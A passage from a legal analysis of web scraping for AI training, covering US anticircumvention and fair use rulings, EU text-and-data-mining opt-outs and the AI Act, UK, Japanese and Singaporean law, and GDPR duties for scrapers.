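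- **Control of access.** SearchGuard can control access even though people read the same pages freely. The judge compared it to a lock with facial recognition that opens for a home's residents and stays shut for others.
- **Authority.** Reddit's users grant it rights in their posts, and Reddit's contract with Google restricts use of the posts and requires protection against unauthorized access. The owner need not have approved SearchGuard in particular.
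- **Circumvention.** SerpApi allegedly used proxies and false user agents. Perplexity could be liable as well, because it allegedly set up and ran the searches itself.

He dismissed the claim under section 1201(b), because SearchGuard controls who gets in and not what they do with the text afterwards.

### Can the two rulings be reconciled?

The two decisions can mostly be reconciled, because the complaints differed. Judge Engelmayer distinguished the California decision on the question of authority, since Google had said only that it had licences, while Reddit described what its contracts required. Reddit also alleged that the snippets themselves were copyrighted, and it owns tens of thousands of posts and comments that it wrote itself. Google had pointed mainly to pictures that may or may not appear beside the search results.

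Stan reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers treated snippets as public facts, which would be hard to reconcile with Judge Engelmayer's ruling in New York. PPC Land describes a narrower decision that follows from Google's own account of its results, and on that reading the judges agree. They seem to disagree more about SearchGuard's purpose. According to PPC Land, Judge Gonzalez Rogers saw it as regulating automated traffic rather than protecting copyrighted works. Judge Engelmayer accepted that a tool can do both.

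| | Ziff Davis v. OpenAI | Google v. SerpApi | Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Robots.txt | SearchGuard | SearchGuard |
| Does it control access to a protected work? | No | Not on pages without copyrighted content | Plausibly yes |
| Copyright owner's authority | Not the issue, since Ziff Davis owns its articles | Not shown | Plausibly shown through contracts |
| Circumvention | No, only disregard of a request | Adequately alleged | Adequately alleged |
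| Result | Dismissed in December 2025, no second attempt | Dismissed in July 2026 and again in November | Main claims continue |

All three rulings came before trial, and none binds other judges. An order that lets a case continue usually can't be appealed immediately, so the differences between them may last for some time. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* recommends that companies specify in their licences who may access the data and who may protect it.

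The newspaper has an easier case than either Google or Reddit. Because it owns the flood article, it can put a CAPTCHA or a login in front of the article on its own authority. If a crawler defeats that barrier, the newspaper avoids both faults that made Google's complaint fail.

But section 1201 applies only to those who get past a barrier or supply the means to do so. OpenAI circumvents nothing when it downloads the article from Common Crawl. A developer that buys a finished dataset from a scraper is also less directly involved in any circumvention than Perplexity, which allegedly ran the searches. The best-known training crawlers, such as GPTBot, mostly obey robots.txt and rarely need to get past a barrier. The statute is therefore a bigger threat to disguised scrapers and their customers than to these crawlers.

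### Fair use and its four factors

If the crawler met no barrier, the newspaper has to sue over the copying itself. A court then weighs four factors to decide whether that copying was fair:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Courts ask whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.
2. The nature of the work. A novel gets more protection than a factual report.
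3. How much of the work the defendant used. A training crawler normally takes the whole article.
4. The effect on the market for the work or on its value.

Most of the fair use argument about AI concerns the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. Copyright doesn't cover facts, so a newspaper that reported how high a river rose cannot object to a model giving that figure. It can object only to the copies the developer made to train the model, and to any answers that repeat its article's wording.

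### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic over books it had collected to train Claude. In June 2025, Judge Alsup ruled on each of the company's activities separately. He found that training on the books was fair use because the model learned from them to write something different, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their work. He also ruled that it was fair use to buy printed books, scan them and discard the paper. But he ruled that it was not fair use to download more than seven million copies from pirate libraries and keep them as a permanent collection.

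The plaintiffs also argued that Claude would produce large numbers of books that compete with theirs. Judge Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well, and found that it was not a harm that copyright law prevents.

The piracy ruling left Anthropic facing a trial on damages, which can reach $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court gave preliminary approval in September 2025. The settlement covers about 482,000 books, or roughly $3,000 each before lawyers' fees. In return, authors and publishers gave up their claims over Anthropic's past conduct with those books, but kept any claims over Claude's output and Anthropic's future conduct.

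Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies made from them. It did not have to withdraw or retrain any version of Claude. Deleting a source file does not change a model trained on it, and the judge had already found the training lawful, so the plaintiffs had little basis for demanding more.

The settlement doesn't keep the same books out of later models either, though such a large payment can change how a developer acquires text. Under Judge Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could buy one printed copy of each book, scan it and train on the text. Most copies would cost far less than $3,000, and the model would learn the same things.

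What counts as proper acquisition is less clear on the web. Fetching a public article from the newspaper's own server looks very different from downloading a book from a pirate library. Bypassing a paywall to get the article would look much more like piracy. Ignoring only robots.txt falls between these two cases, and the Bartz ruling doesn't settle how a court should treat it.

### Kadrey v. Meta

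Two days after the Bartz ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria, in the same federal district, ruled for Meta in a case that thirteen authors had brought over its Llama models. Meta had also used pirate libraries. Even so, Chhabria's opinion was more encouraging to authors than Judge Alsup's.

Judge Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative, but he gave more weight to market harm, and he thought the authors had chosen their weakest arguments. They argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but the tests in evidence got no more than about 50 words from any of them. They also argued that they had lost the chance to sell training licences. He considered this circular, because an author loses a licence fee only if the law requires a licence, which was the question he had to decide.

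He found a third argument, "market dilution", much stronger. A model trained on books can produce endless competing books, which could reduce sales of the originals even if the model never copies a sentence. He wrote that this argument might win many cases, but that the plaintiffs had barely raised it and had offered no useful evidence. His ruling therefore covered only the thirteen plaintiffs and did not declare Meta's training lawful in general.

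Unlike Judge Alsup, he treated the pirated downloads as a step towards training and did not condemn them separately. He left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated files with others while downloading them.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, was the first federal appeals court to hear a fair use case about AI training. The defendant, Ross Intelligence, had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. The search engine competed with Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters.

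*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the court's opinion, describes how Ross trained its system. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor's writers framed the questions using thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in an opinion. Ross then trained its program on the memos to match questions with the passages that answer them. The finished product showed users only the opinions, which are free of copyright, and not the headnotes.

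The trial judge ruled against Ross in February 2025, finding that it had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. According to Ballard Spahr (2025), Ross won on the nature of the work and the amount used but lost on market effect, which the judge considered most important. He counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, even if Thomson Reuters had never sold such data. Judge Chhabria later refused to count that kind of harm, calling the reasoning circular.

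Ross told the appeals court that its use was "spectacularly transformative", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025). At the June 2026 hearing, its lawyer warned that the case put "the core technology of the AI revolution" in question, and a judge interrupted within moments to ask about market effect (Third Circuit transcript, 2026).

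The court ruled for Thomson Reuters on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court found that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose while aiming to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross had advertised itself against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to it.

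Opinions differ on how much the Thomson Reuters v. Ross ruling matters for chatbots. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rightholders, published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), considers the ruling a disservice to fair use and thinks the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies copyright to wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways. Before the ruling, Jahner noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026) that Ross's system generated no text, used summaries with little creativity, and competed more directly with its source than Claude or ChatGPT does.

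Not all the differences Jahner lists favour chatbot developers. Novels and magazine features are more creative than headnotes, so a developer that trains on them has a weaker case on the second fair use factor. Direct competition helped Thomson Reuters most, but a developer can reasonably argue that a general chatbot doesn't substitute for any single book. That argument is harder to make for a chatbot that answers a question about last night's flood from the newspaper's own report.

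| Case | How the defendant got the text | Market harm | The product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz (Anthropic won on training, lost on piracy) | Decisive for the pirated library | Judge rejected the theory of competing books | No copies in the output, which helped Anthropic |
| Kadrey (Meta won) | Piracy mattered little | Decisive, because the authors lacked evidence | Llama repeated very little of the books |
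| Ross (Thomson Reuters won) | Through a contractor, with no licence | Important, since Ross meant to replace Westlaw | Decisive, as a direct competitor with a similar purpose |

Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use* reports that Thomson Reuters accused Ross of bad faith for using the contractor after Thomson Reuters had refused Ross a licence. How Ross acquired the headnotes could have mattered more to the decision, but the court summed up its holding in terms of purpose and competition.

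### The New York Times case

None of these three rulings depended on text crawled from the open web. The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which began in December 2023 and is also before Judge Stein, does involve such text. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers assert claims over 10.8 million works and that, as of 2 November 2026, both sides were still waiting for a ruling on fair use. If the court treated each work separately, damages at the ordinary statutory minimum of $750 per work would come to $8.1 billion.

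Microsoft asked for judgment in its favour in September, as Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use* reports. The US government told the judge that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad infringement liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The government's brief carries political weight but doesn't bind the court.

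The developers' best argument is that training extracts patterns from text and doesn't offer the text to readers. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group quoted by Rijo, calls this "among the most clearly transformative uses a court has been asked to evaluate". Rightholders reply that developers copy whole articles to sell products that answer the same questions. In Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*, the news organisations warn of a world where technology companies may freely copy entire articles. Ross lost even though its product never displayed the text it had copied, which gives rightholders a useful precedent.

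The two sides also disagree about licences. Developers say that counting lost training fees as harm assumes they needed a licence in the first place, as Judge Chhabria thought, and that nobody could negotiate with the owner of every web page. Rightholders can point to an existing market, in which Reddit licenses its posts to Google and OpenAI. Judge Engelmayer accepted as plausible that scraping had removed Perplexity's reason to buy a licence. Such deals show that licensing is practical for large publishers, but it may not work for the small sites that make up much of a training corpus, whose owners would probably receive very little.

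Market dilution may be the hardest issue. Several briefs on OpenAI's side attack the theory, and one good reason to resist it is that copyright has never protected authors from competitors who write new works in the same genre. Rightholders answer that no human competitor first copies millions of works and then writes at a machine's speed. The theory seems to fit formulaic fiction or stock explanations better than news, because a model cannot learn about last night's flood from pretraining that ended months earlier. For news, retrieval probably causes more harm.

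On 29 October the Wikimedia Foundation asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It argues that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. If Judge Stein agreed, the newspaper could demand payment when ChatGPT repeats its flood article to a reader, but would have no claim over the copy OpenAI used for training.

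## What legal force does an opt-out have in Europe and elsewhere?

EU copyright law lets publishers decide in advance whether a developer needs permission to train on their articles, whereas a US publisher may have to wait years for a judge to decide. Under the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market, a developer may copy the flood article for training without a licence unless the newspaper has opted out in the proper form. A line in robots.txt, which Judge Stein compared to a sign on a lawn, can therefore make unlicensed copying in the EU unlawful.

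### Article 4, step by step

The directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for mining in scientific research, and rightholders can't opt out of it. Article 4 applies to everyone, including companies. If a developer in Ireland fetches the flood article for training, Article 4 works like this:

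1. **Lawful access.** The developer must have lawful access to the article. A page that anyone can open normally qualifies, but an article behind a paywall that the crawler has bypassed does not.
2. **Permitted copying.** The developer may copy the article for mining and keep the copy for as long as the mining requires. It needs no licence and owes no payment.
3. **Reservation.** The permission doesn't apply if the rightholder has "expressly reserved" this use in an appropriate manner. For online content, the directive gives machine-readable means as its example.

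If the newspaper has made a valid reservation and no other exception applies, copying without a licence infringes its copyright, and it can ask a national court for an injunction and damages. Lawenda notes that a website's terms may also exclude the general exception in Article 4, because the directive voids contract terms that contradict the research exception but not terms that contradict Article 4.

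Article 4 does not specify what happens when an owner opts out after a work has already been copied. If a developer copied the flood article in 2023, before the newspaper opted out, the copy was presumably lawful. It is less clear whether the developer may copy it again for a new training run in 2026, after the newspaper has opted out. The developer could argue that the original permission covers continued mining, while the newspaper could argue that each new copy needs its own permission. The Apertus team avoided this problem by applying the robots.txt rules of 2025 to older crawls.

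### What counts as machine-readable?

The directive doesn't name a format. Recital 18, part of the preamble that explains the directive's rules, mentions metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples of machine-readable means. Any program can load a page that says "no AI training", but in 2019 few crawlers could have understood the sentence and acted on it. National laws also differ, as Lawenda shows for five countries:

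| Country | What the law requires of an opt-out for online works |
|---|---|
| Germany | Machine-readable form, without which the opt-out has no effect |
| Poland | A machine-readable format, together with metadata |
| Czech Republic | An express and appropriate reservation by machine-readable means |
| Hungary | An objection made in advance, in machine-readable form |
| Slovakia | An express reservation, with no stated rule on form |

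Slovak courts still have to interpret their statute in line with the directive, so the gap between Slovakia and Poland may be smaller than it looks.

The best-known dispute over the form an opt-out must take is *Kneschke v. LAION*. LAION is a German non-profit that published a dataset of 5.85 billion pairs of images and descriptions for training AI. The dataset contains links to the images, but LAION downloaded the images to check that they matched their descriptions. It took one of them, a photograph by Robert Kneschke, from the website of a stock photo agency. The site prohibited automated downloading, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*.

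The Regional Court of Hamburg ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception, so it didn't need to decide whether the agency's ban was a valid opt-out. But it said that a statement in ordinary language might be machine-readable, partly because the EU's AI Act calls for developers to use "state-of-the-art technologies" to find opt-outs, and modern AI can interpret such statements. Lawenda quotes the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais, who calls this view "contrary to Recital 18".

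Kneschke appealed to the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg and lost again in December 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that the court agreed LAION could use the research exception as a non-commercial association that conducts AI research. The court also found the copying lawful under the general exception, because Kneschke had not shown that software could act on the agency's wording in 2021, when LAION copied the picture. By that reasoning, the same wording could be a valid opt-out today. The court did not settle on a format. It called the issue disputed and the legal requirement open to any technology, and it listed robots.txt and the TDM Reservation Protocol among the forms under discussion.

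The appeal court also treated the agency's reservation as Kneschke's own, because the agency held a licence from him. That helps photographers who have no website where they could post a robots.txt file. It may also help shop owners whose platform refuses AI training by default, although hosting their texts doesn't necessarily give the platform a licence like the agency's.

The District Court of Amsterdam took a stricter view in October 2024, in *DPG Media v. HowardsHome*. Dutch publishers had sued a news monitoring service that copied from their sites. The publishers' robots.txt excluded certain AI crawlers, but the court found this insufficient as an opt-out. One could read the ruling to mean that a refusal protects only against the crawlers it names. The newspaper's sample file, which refuses GPTBot, would then not reserve any rights against a start-up's unknown crawler. On a narrower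 reading, refusing AI crawlers does not cover news monitoring because it is a different use. That reading would leave room to argue that a long list of AI crawlers shows a general objection to AI training. A signal that names the purpose, such as the one four large developers endorsed in October 2026, would avoid the problem for training.

According to Lawenda, the Budapest Court of Appeal accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection in December 2024, in a dispute over a search engine that had indexed a website. Among these rulings, this one gives the clearest support to the most common method of opting out, but it doesn't bind courts in other countries.

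The argument over natural language affects few opt-outs among ordinary websites. Lawenda searched the terms pages of a sample of sites in the same five countries and estimated that the share of reachable sites that opt out in their terms ranges from 0.005 per cent in Slovakia to 0.092 per cent in Poland. In Germany, counting sites that opt out only in their terms would raise the number of opt-outs by about 5 per cent. The argument matters more for pictures, because many of the largest image sites prohibit scraping in their terms.

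Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. Six days later, Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, reported that the judges were poised to refer questions about text and data mining, machine-readable opt-outs and the research exception to the EU's Court of Justice. The German court will announce its decision on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). If it refers the case, website owners will probably wait more than a year for an answer, which would apply throughout the EU.

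### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

To enforce its opt-out under copyright law, a newspaper has to find out that a developer copied its articles, and then sue. The EU's 2024 AI Act adds a duty that a public authority enforces. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must cover how the provider identifies and respects reservations under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. This duty also applies to developers who give their models away under an open-source licence, although they are exempt from some of the Act's other duties.

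The duty has applied since August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027. To help companies comply, independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its copyright chapter make these commitments about crawling:

- **Robots.txt.** Their crawlers will read and follow it as the IETF's standard defines it.
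- **Other opt-outs.** They will also respect other machine-readable protocols that a standards body has adopted, or that are technically workable and widely used by rightholders.
- **Technical barriers.** They will not circumvent effective technical measures, and in particular will respect paywalls and subscription limits.
- **Piracy sites.** Their crawlers will exclude websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area have recognised as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale.

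Signatories also promise to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works and to give rightholders a contact for complaints. The Code encourages, but does not require, companies that run a search engine to make sure an AI opt-out doesn't harm a site's place in search results.

These commitments leave gaps. They let signatories crawl a piracy site until a European court or authority has acted against it. They also cover only crawling by the signatory or on its behalf, whereas a developer can obtain a pirate library through file sharing. A draft of the Code would have required signatories to check for protected content in datasets they got from others, but the final version omits this. A signatory can therefore keep its crawling promises and still download the flood article from Common Crawl's archive. Keeping those promises doesn't make the download lawful, because under the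 Code's own terms, following it does not amount to compliance with copyright law, and rightholders may still opt out by other appropriate means, as Lawenda points out.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused to sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it made none of the copyright commitments. Companies that don't sign still have the duty under the Act and must show in another way that they meet it.

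| | Copyright law | AI Act, Article 53(1)(c) | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Anyone who copies a work in the EU | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Companies that signed the chapter |
| Who enforces it | The rightholder, in a national court | The Commission | The Commission takes it into account when it supervises the Act |
| Consequence of a breach | Injunction and damages | Fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No separate penalty, but the company loses a simple way to show compliance |

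The Commission gained its powers to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a provider to comply and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. These powers are a much greater threat to a large developer than one newspaper's lawsuit. But the Act requires a policy, so ignoring a single robots.txt file may be weak evidence of a breach unless it is part of a pattern. Any fine goes to public funds, not to the newspaper.

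It is also unclear which signals besides robots.txt a developer has to recognise. From 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, the Commission consulted on a list of accepted protocols, but it had not published one by October 2026, according to Lawenda. Until it publishes one, a publisher that relies only on the TDM Reservation Protocol can't be sure that a signatory has to check for that protocol. Putting the refusal in robots.txt as well is safer.

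### The Advocate General's opinion in Like Company

The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether Article 4 covers AI training. It could do so in *Like Company v. Google*, its first case about generative AI, but it may not. Like Company, which runs Hungarian websites, says that Google used its articles to train the models behind the chatbot Gemini, and that Gemini reproduced them in its answers between June 2023 and May 2024. A court in Budapest asked the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about the answers.

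Like Company relies on the right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, not on copyright in the articles. Its example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, a user asked Gemini to summarise the article, and the answer gave the dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned.

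On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the Court, published his opinion recommending that it refuse to answer both training questions. He found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he does not consider training an "online use" of a press publication, the only use the publishers' right covers (Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026)).

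He discusses training anyway, for completeness. In Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, he warns that on these hypothetical matters he will sometimes express "a provisional view only". His reasoning has three main steps:

1. Training involves reproducing works, so it needs either permission or an exception.
2. The text and data mining exception covers those reproductions as a rule.
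3. The "three-step test" does not change this. Under that test, an exception must apply to a special case, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the rightholder.

*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the exception still has two limits. Developers may not collect text from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries or circumvent technical protection, and they must respect opt-outs. Szpunar names robots.txt as a common opt-out method and mentions Google-Extended, Google's own opt-out from Gemini training. He thinks even a reservation in a site's terms could suffice if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. This is close to the Hamburg appeal court's reasoning and would make the terms of many image sites more effective as crawlers improve.

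Szpunar is more demanding about retrieval. He thinks Google could infringe the publisher's right in two ways when Gemini fetches an article to answer a question. Gemini might reach the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall or a block on scraping, or its answer might follow the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Repeating the facts is allowed. He also rejects Google's argument that a publisher who leaves articles open to everyone has implicitly agreed to this use. But Rijo reports that Szpunar doubts the dolphin answer infringes Like Company's right.

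The opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun their deliberations and have set no date for a judgment. The Court often follows its Advocates General. If it does here, Szpunar's remarks on training will remain advice, and the LAION case could be the first to produce a binding answer. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, had already urged the Court to be cautious because the facts of the Hungarian case were unclear.

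### Objections to the opinion

A Munich court had read the exception more narrowly a year earlier, in a dispute over song lyrics in OpenAI's models. According to the headnotes in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's online collection of court decisions, German law's version of Article 4 covers the copies a developer makes while assembling training data, but not those it makes by training the model. The court reasoned that training does more than prepare for data mining. It also held that a model contains a copy of a text it has memorised, even though the text is spread across the model's parameters.

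If the Munich court is right, a developer could include a website's text in a corpus when the owner has not opted out, but could not store that text in a model. Opt-outs would matter less, because the developer would need a licence for memorised works whether or not the owner had opted out. The best argument against this reading is that the AI Act requires model providers to respect Article 4 opt-outs, which would make little sense if Article 4 had nothing to do with training. A critic can reply that a 2024 law cannot widen an exception that lawmakers adopted in 2019, before ChatGPT existed.

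Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) disagree with Szpunar in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, which Google funded. They argue that training is not reproduction, because a model encodes statistical patterns and does not fix protected expression. They add that more evidence about the technical steps would be valuable. Even if they are right about training, a developer still copies articles when collecting them, and an opt-out could make those copies unlawful.

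The competition scholar Thibault Schrepel objects to the economics in Szpunar's opinion. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) counts 34 claims about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The most important is that publishers have a "strong bargaining position", because chatbots need news and publishers can block scraping. But Szpunar also accepts that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may disappear from search results. A chatbot that loses one publisher can use another. Schrepel also notes that Szpunar cites none of the five competition authorities that have examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020.

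This is a serious objection to Szpunar's account of retrieval. It is weaker for training, which publishers can refuse through Google-Extended without leaving search.

### Does an EU opt-out reach training in the United States?

Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs the copying that happens there, and much frontier model training happens in the United States. If a developer crawls the newspaper's site from Virginia and trains its model in Texas, the newspaper will struggle to show that anyone made a copy in the EU. It may then have no claim under Article 4, however clear its opt-out was.

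Recital 106 of the AI Act calls for every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market to comply with the copyright duties, wherever the copying took place. It is meant to prevent developers from avoiding EU rules by copying works abroad. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) examines whether the recital improperly extends the Act beyond Europe's borders. Quintais thinks it creates more confusion than clarity, according to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025).

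But Article 53 requires a policy for complying with *EU* copyright law. A developer can argue that EU copyright law does not apply to copying in Texas, so its policy need not cover that copying, and that a recital cannot create a duty on its own. The Commission could answer that the Act regulates products. A toy sold in Europe must meet European safety rules wherever it was made, and a model could likewise have to meet European conditions on its training data. On that view, the Commission could fine a US developer for ignoring European opt-outs even though the newspaper could not sue it for infringement in the EU.

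In practice, this dispute matters less for companies that signed the Code than for Meta, xAI and developers elsewhere that made no promise to follow robots.txt. The signatories' promise is not limited to crawlers in Europe.

Szpunar treats protection against training outside the EU as a hypothetical question, so the Court can decide the case without settling it. He is firmer about chatbot answers, concluding that EU law may regulate them under the principle of territoriality. A publisher may therefore have a stronger case against an answer shown to a reader in Budapest than against training outside the EU.

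National courts may go further. On 31 July 2026 LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered a company to stop copying several songs in the United States to train a music-generating model. Each breach could cost the company up to €250,000. The order suggests that a developer can't always avoid a European court by training abroad. It doesn't necessarily extend German copyright to the United States, because a court can sometimes apply another country's law to what happened in that country.

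### Britain, Japan and Singapore

The United Kingdom left the EU without adopting the 2019 directive. British law allows copying for text and data analysis only in non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model in Britain generally needs a licence, whether or not the website has opted out. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception with an opt-out, much like Article 4. Musicians, writers and publishers objected strongly, and only 3 per cent of respondents to the government's online survey supported the plan. In March 2026 the government reported that it no longer had a preferred option, leaving the existing law in place.

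In principle, this protects the newspaper better than EU law, because the newspaper doesn't have to do anything to refuse. But the protection covers only training in Britain. The picture agency Getty Images sued the image-generator company Stability AI, but dropped its claim about training during the 2025 trial because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. The High Court then held that the finished model was not an "infringing copy", since it did not store Getty's pictures. Under that ruling, a developer could train abroad without a licence and offer the model in Britain.

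Japan permits much more. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has allowed people to use a work, even commercially, if their purpose is not to enjoy the ideas or feelings it expresses or to let others enjoy them. Analysing text to train a model usually qualifies. The statute contains no opt-out, but it excludes uses that would "unreasonably prejudice" the copyright owner.

A refusal can still matter indirectly. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs said in 2024 guidance that copying from a site may cause unreasonable prejudice if the site uses robots.txt or a password to keep out AI crawlers and the circumstances suggest that its owner plans to sell the content as a database for analysis. In Japan, robots.txt could therefore help a newspaper with a data business, but probably not a blogger with nothing to sell. In August 2025 three of Japan's largest newspaper companies, Yomiuri, Nikkei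 and Asahi, sued Perplexity in Tokyo. Those cases concern an AI search engine's answers, which are harder to defend under Article 30-4 because people read them.

Singapore gives owners even less power to refuse. Section 244 of its Copyright Act 2021 allows copying for "computational data analysis", including by companies, and section 187 voids contract terms that would exclude or restrict this permission. A ban on AI training in the newspaper's terms would therefore have no effect on copying that meets the statute's conditions.

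Those conditions give barriers some legal force. The developer must have lawful access, and the statute lists bypassing a paywall as an example of unlawful access. Developers may not knowingly use infringing copies, and they may share the copies they make only for joint research or to let others verify the results. A company in Singapore could train its own model on the flood article, but it could not rely on section 244 to publish the article in a public dataset. To keep the article out of training there, the newspaper would have to put it behind a paywall.

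## What can privacy law require of those who scrape?

If the flood article names a resident and mentions that she broke her hip on the stairs, it contains her personal data under EU law. A developer that copies the article for training may therefore owe duties to her as well as to the newspaper, even though she doesn't own the copyright and can't edit the newspaper's robots.txt.

Those duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers any information about a person whom someone could identify, directly or by combining it with other information. A name or a photograph counts, and so may a forum post under a nickname. The law still applies to information that has been published. It also binds companies outside the EU when they handle people's data to offer them services in the EU.

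In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, issued *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for public consultation. The guidelines treat extracting, cleaning and storing scraped personal data as processing regulated by the GDPR. A developer that reuses a dataset someone else scraped needs its own legal basis. In principle, then, the GDPR still applies to the resident's data after it passes through Common Crawl's archive into a developer's corpus, where the newspaper's terms of service and the US ban on circumvention have little effect.

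### The legitimate interests test

The GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. Consent is the best known, but a crawler's operator has no practical way to ask millions of strangers. The EDPB adds that people don't consent to scraping by putting their data online, and that a site without a robots.txt file hasn't consented for them. Private developers therefore mostly rely on "legitimate interests", a basis that doesn't require permission. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on AI models* (2024) applies its three-part test to AI:

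1. **Interest.** The developer must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest. Building a conversational assistant can qualify.
2. **Necessity.** The developer must need the personal data, and no equally effective but less intrusive method may exist. It should consider artificial data and narrower collection.
3. **Balance.** The rights and interests of the people in the data must not outweigh the developer's interest. Regulators look at how sensitive the data is, what could happen to those people, and whether they could reasonably expect the use.

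The third part is usually the hardest for a scraper. In one of the EDPB's examples, people upload material to an open platform that warns them about scraping, so they can expect AI developers to collect it. In another, the platform uses robots.txt and a CAPTCHA and states that it doesn't allow AI training, so its users can't reasonably expect developers to take their data. A site's refusal therefore counts in its users' favour, even though they didn't write it.

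If the balance goes against the developer, safeguards beyond those the GDPR already requires can change the result. For scraping, the EDPB suggests excluding pages behind a login and sources that could expose vulnerable people. It also suggests an opt-out list that people can join before collection starts, and measures to stop the model from repeating what it memorised. Separately, under the duty to collect no more than necessary, developers should skip sites that clearly refuse scraping and filter out items with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers.

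These demands don't rule out large corpora. The EDPB thinks a text model could generally pass the balancing test if its developer used only freely accessible material that people had clearly made public themselves, respected copyright opt-outs and adopted several other safeguards. A company that collected voice recordings without any protection to build a voice generator would fail the test. The flood article fits neither example neatly because the newspaper, not the resident, published her details.

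The French regulator, the CNIL, takes a similar approach. Its *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026) confirms that scraping is not unlawful in itself but calls for a case-by-case analysis. According to Inside Privacy's *CNIL Publishes Recommendations on Legitimate Interest as a Legal Basis*, the mandatory measures include setting precise collection criteria, excluding certain kinds of data and promptly deleting irrelevant data. Hogan Lovells' *Development of an AI system* also lists excluding sites that object through robots.txt or a CAPTCHA. Ignoring robots.txt in France can therefore undermine a developer's legal basis under privacy law, regardless of who owns the copyright.

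However, a site's operator sets its robots.txt, and the newspaper might welcome crawlers while the resident objects to them. Other sites may also repeat her story. The CNIL's *S'opposer à la collecte de données par des robots moissonneurs* (2026) calls such opt-out methods fallible and unsuited to personal data. A personal opt-out list fits her case better, but she would have to know which developers to contact, and a developer that filtered out her name might also remove information about other people who share it.

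### Health, politics and other sensitive data

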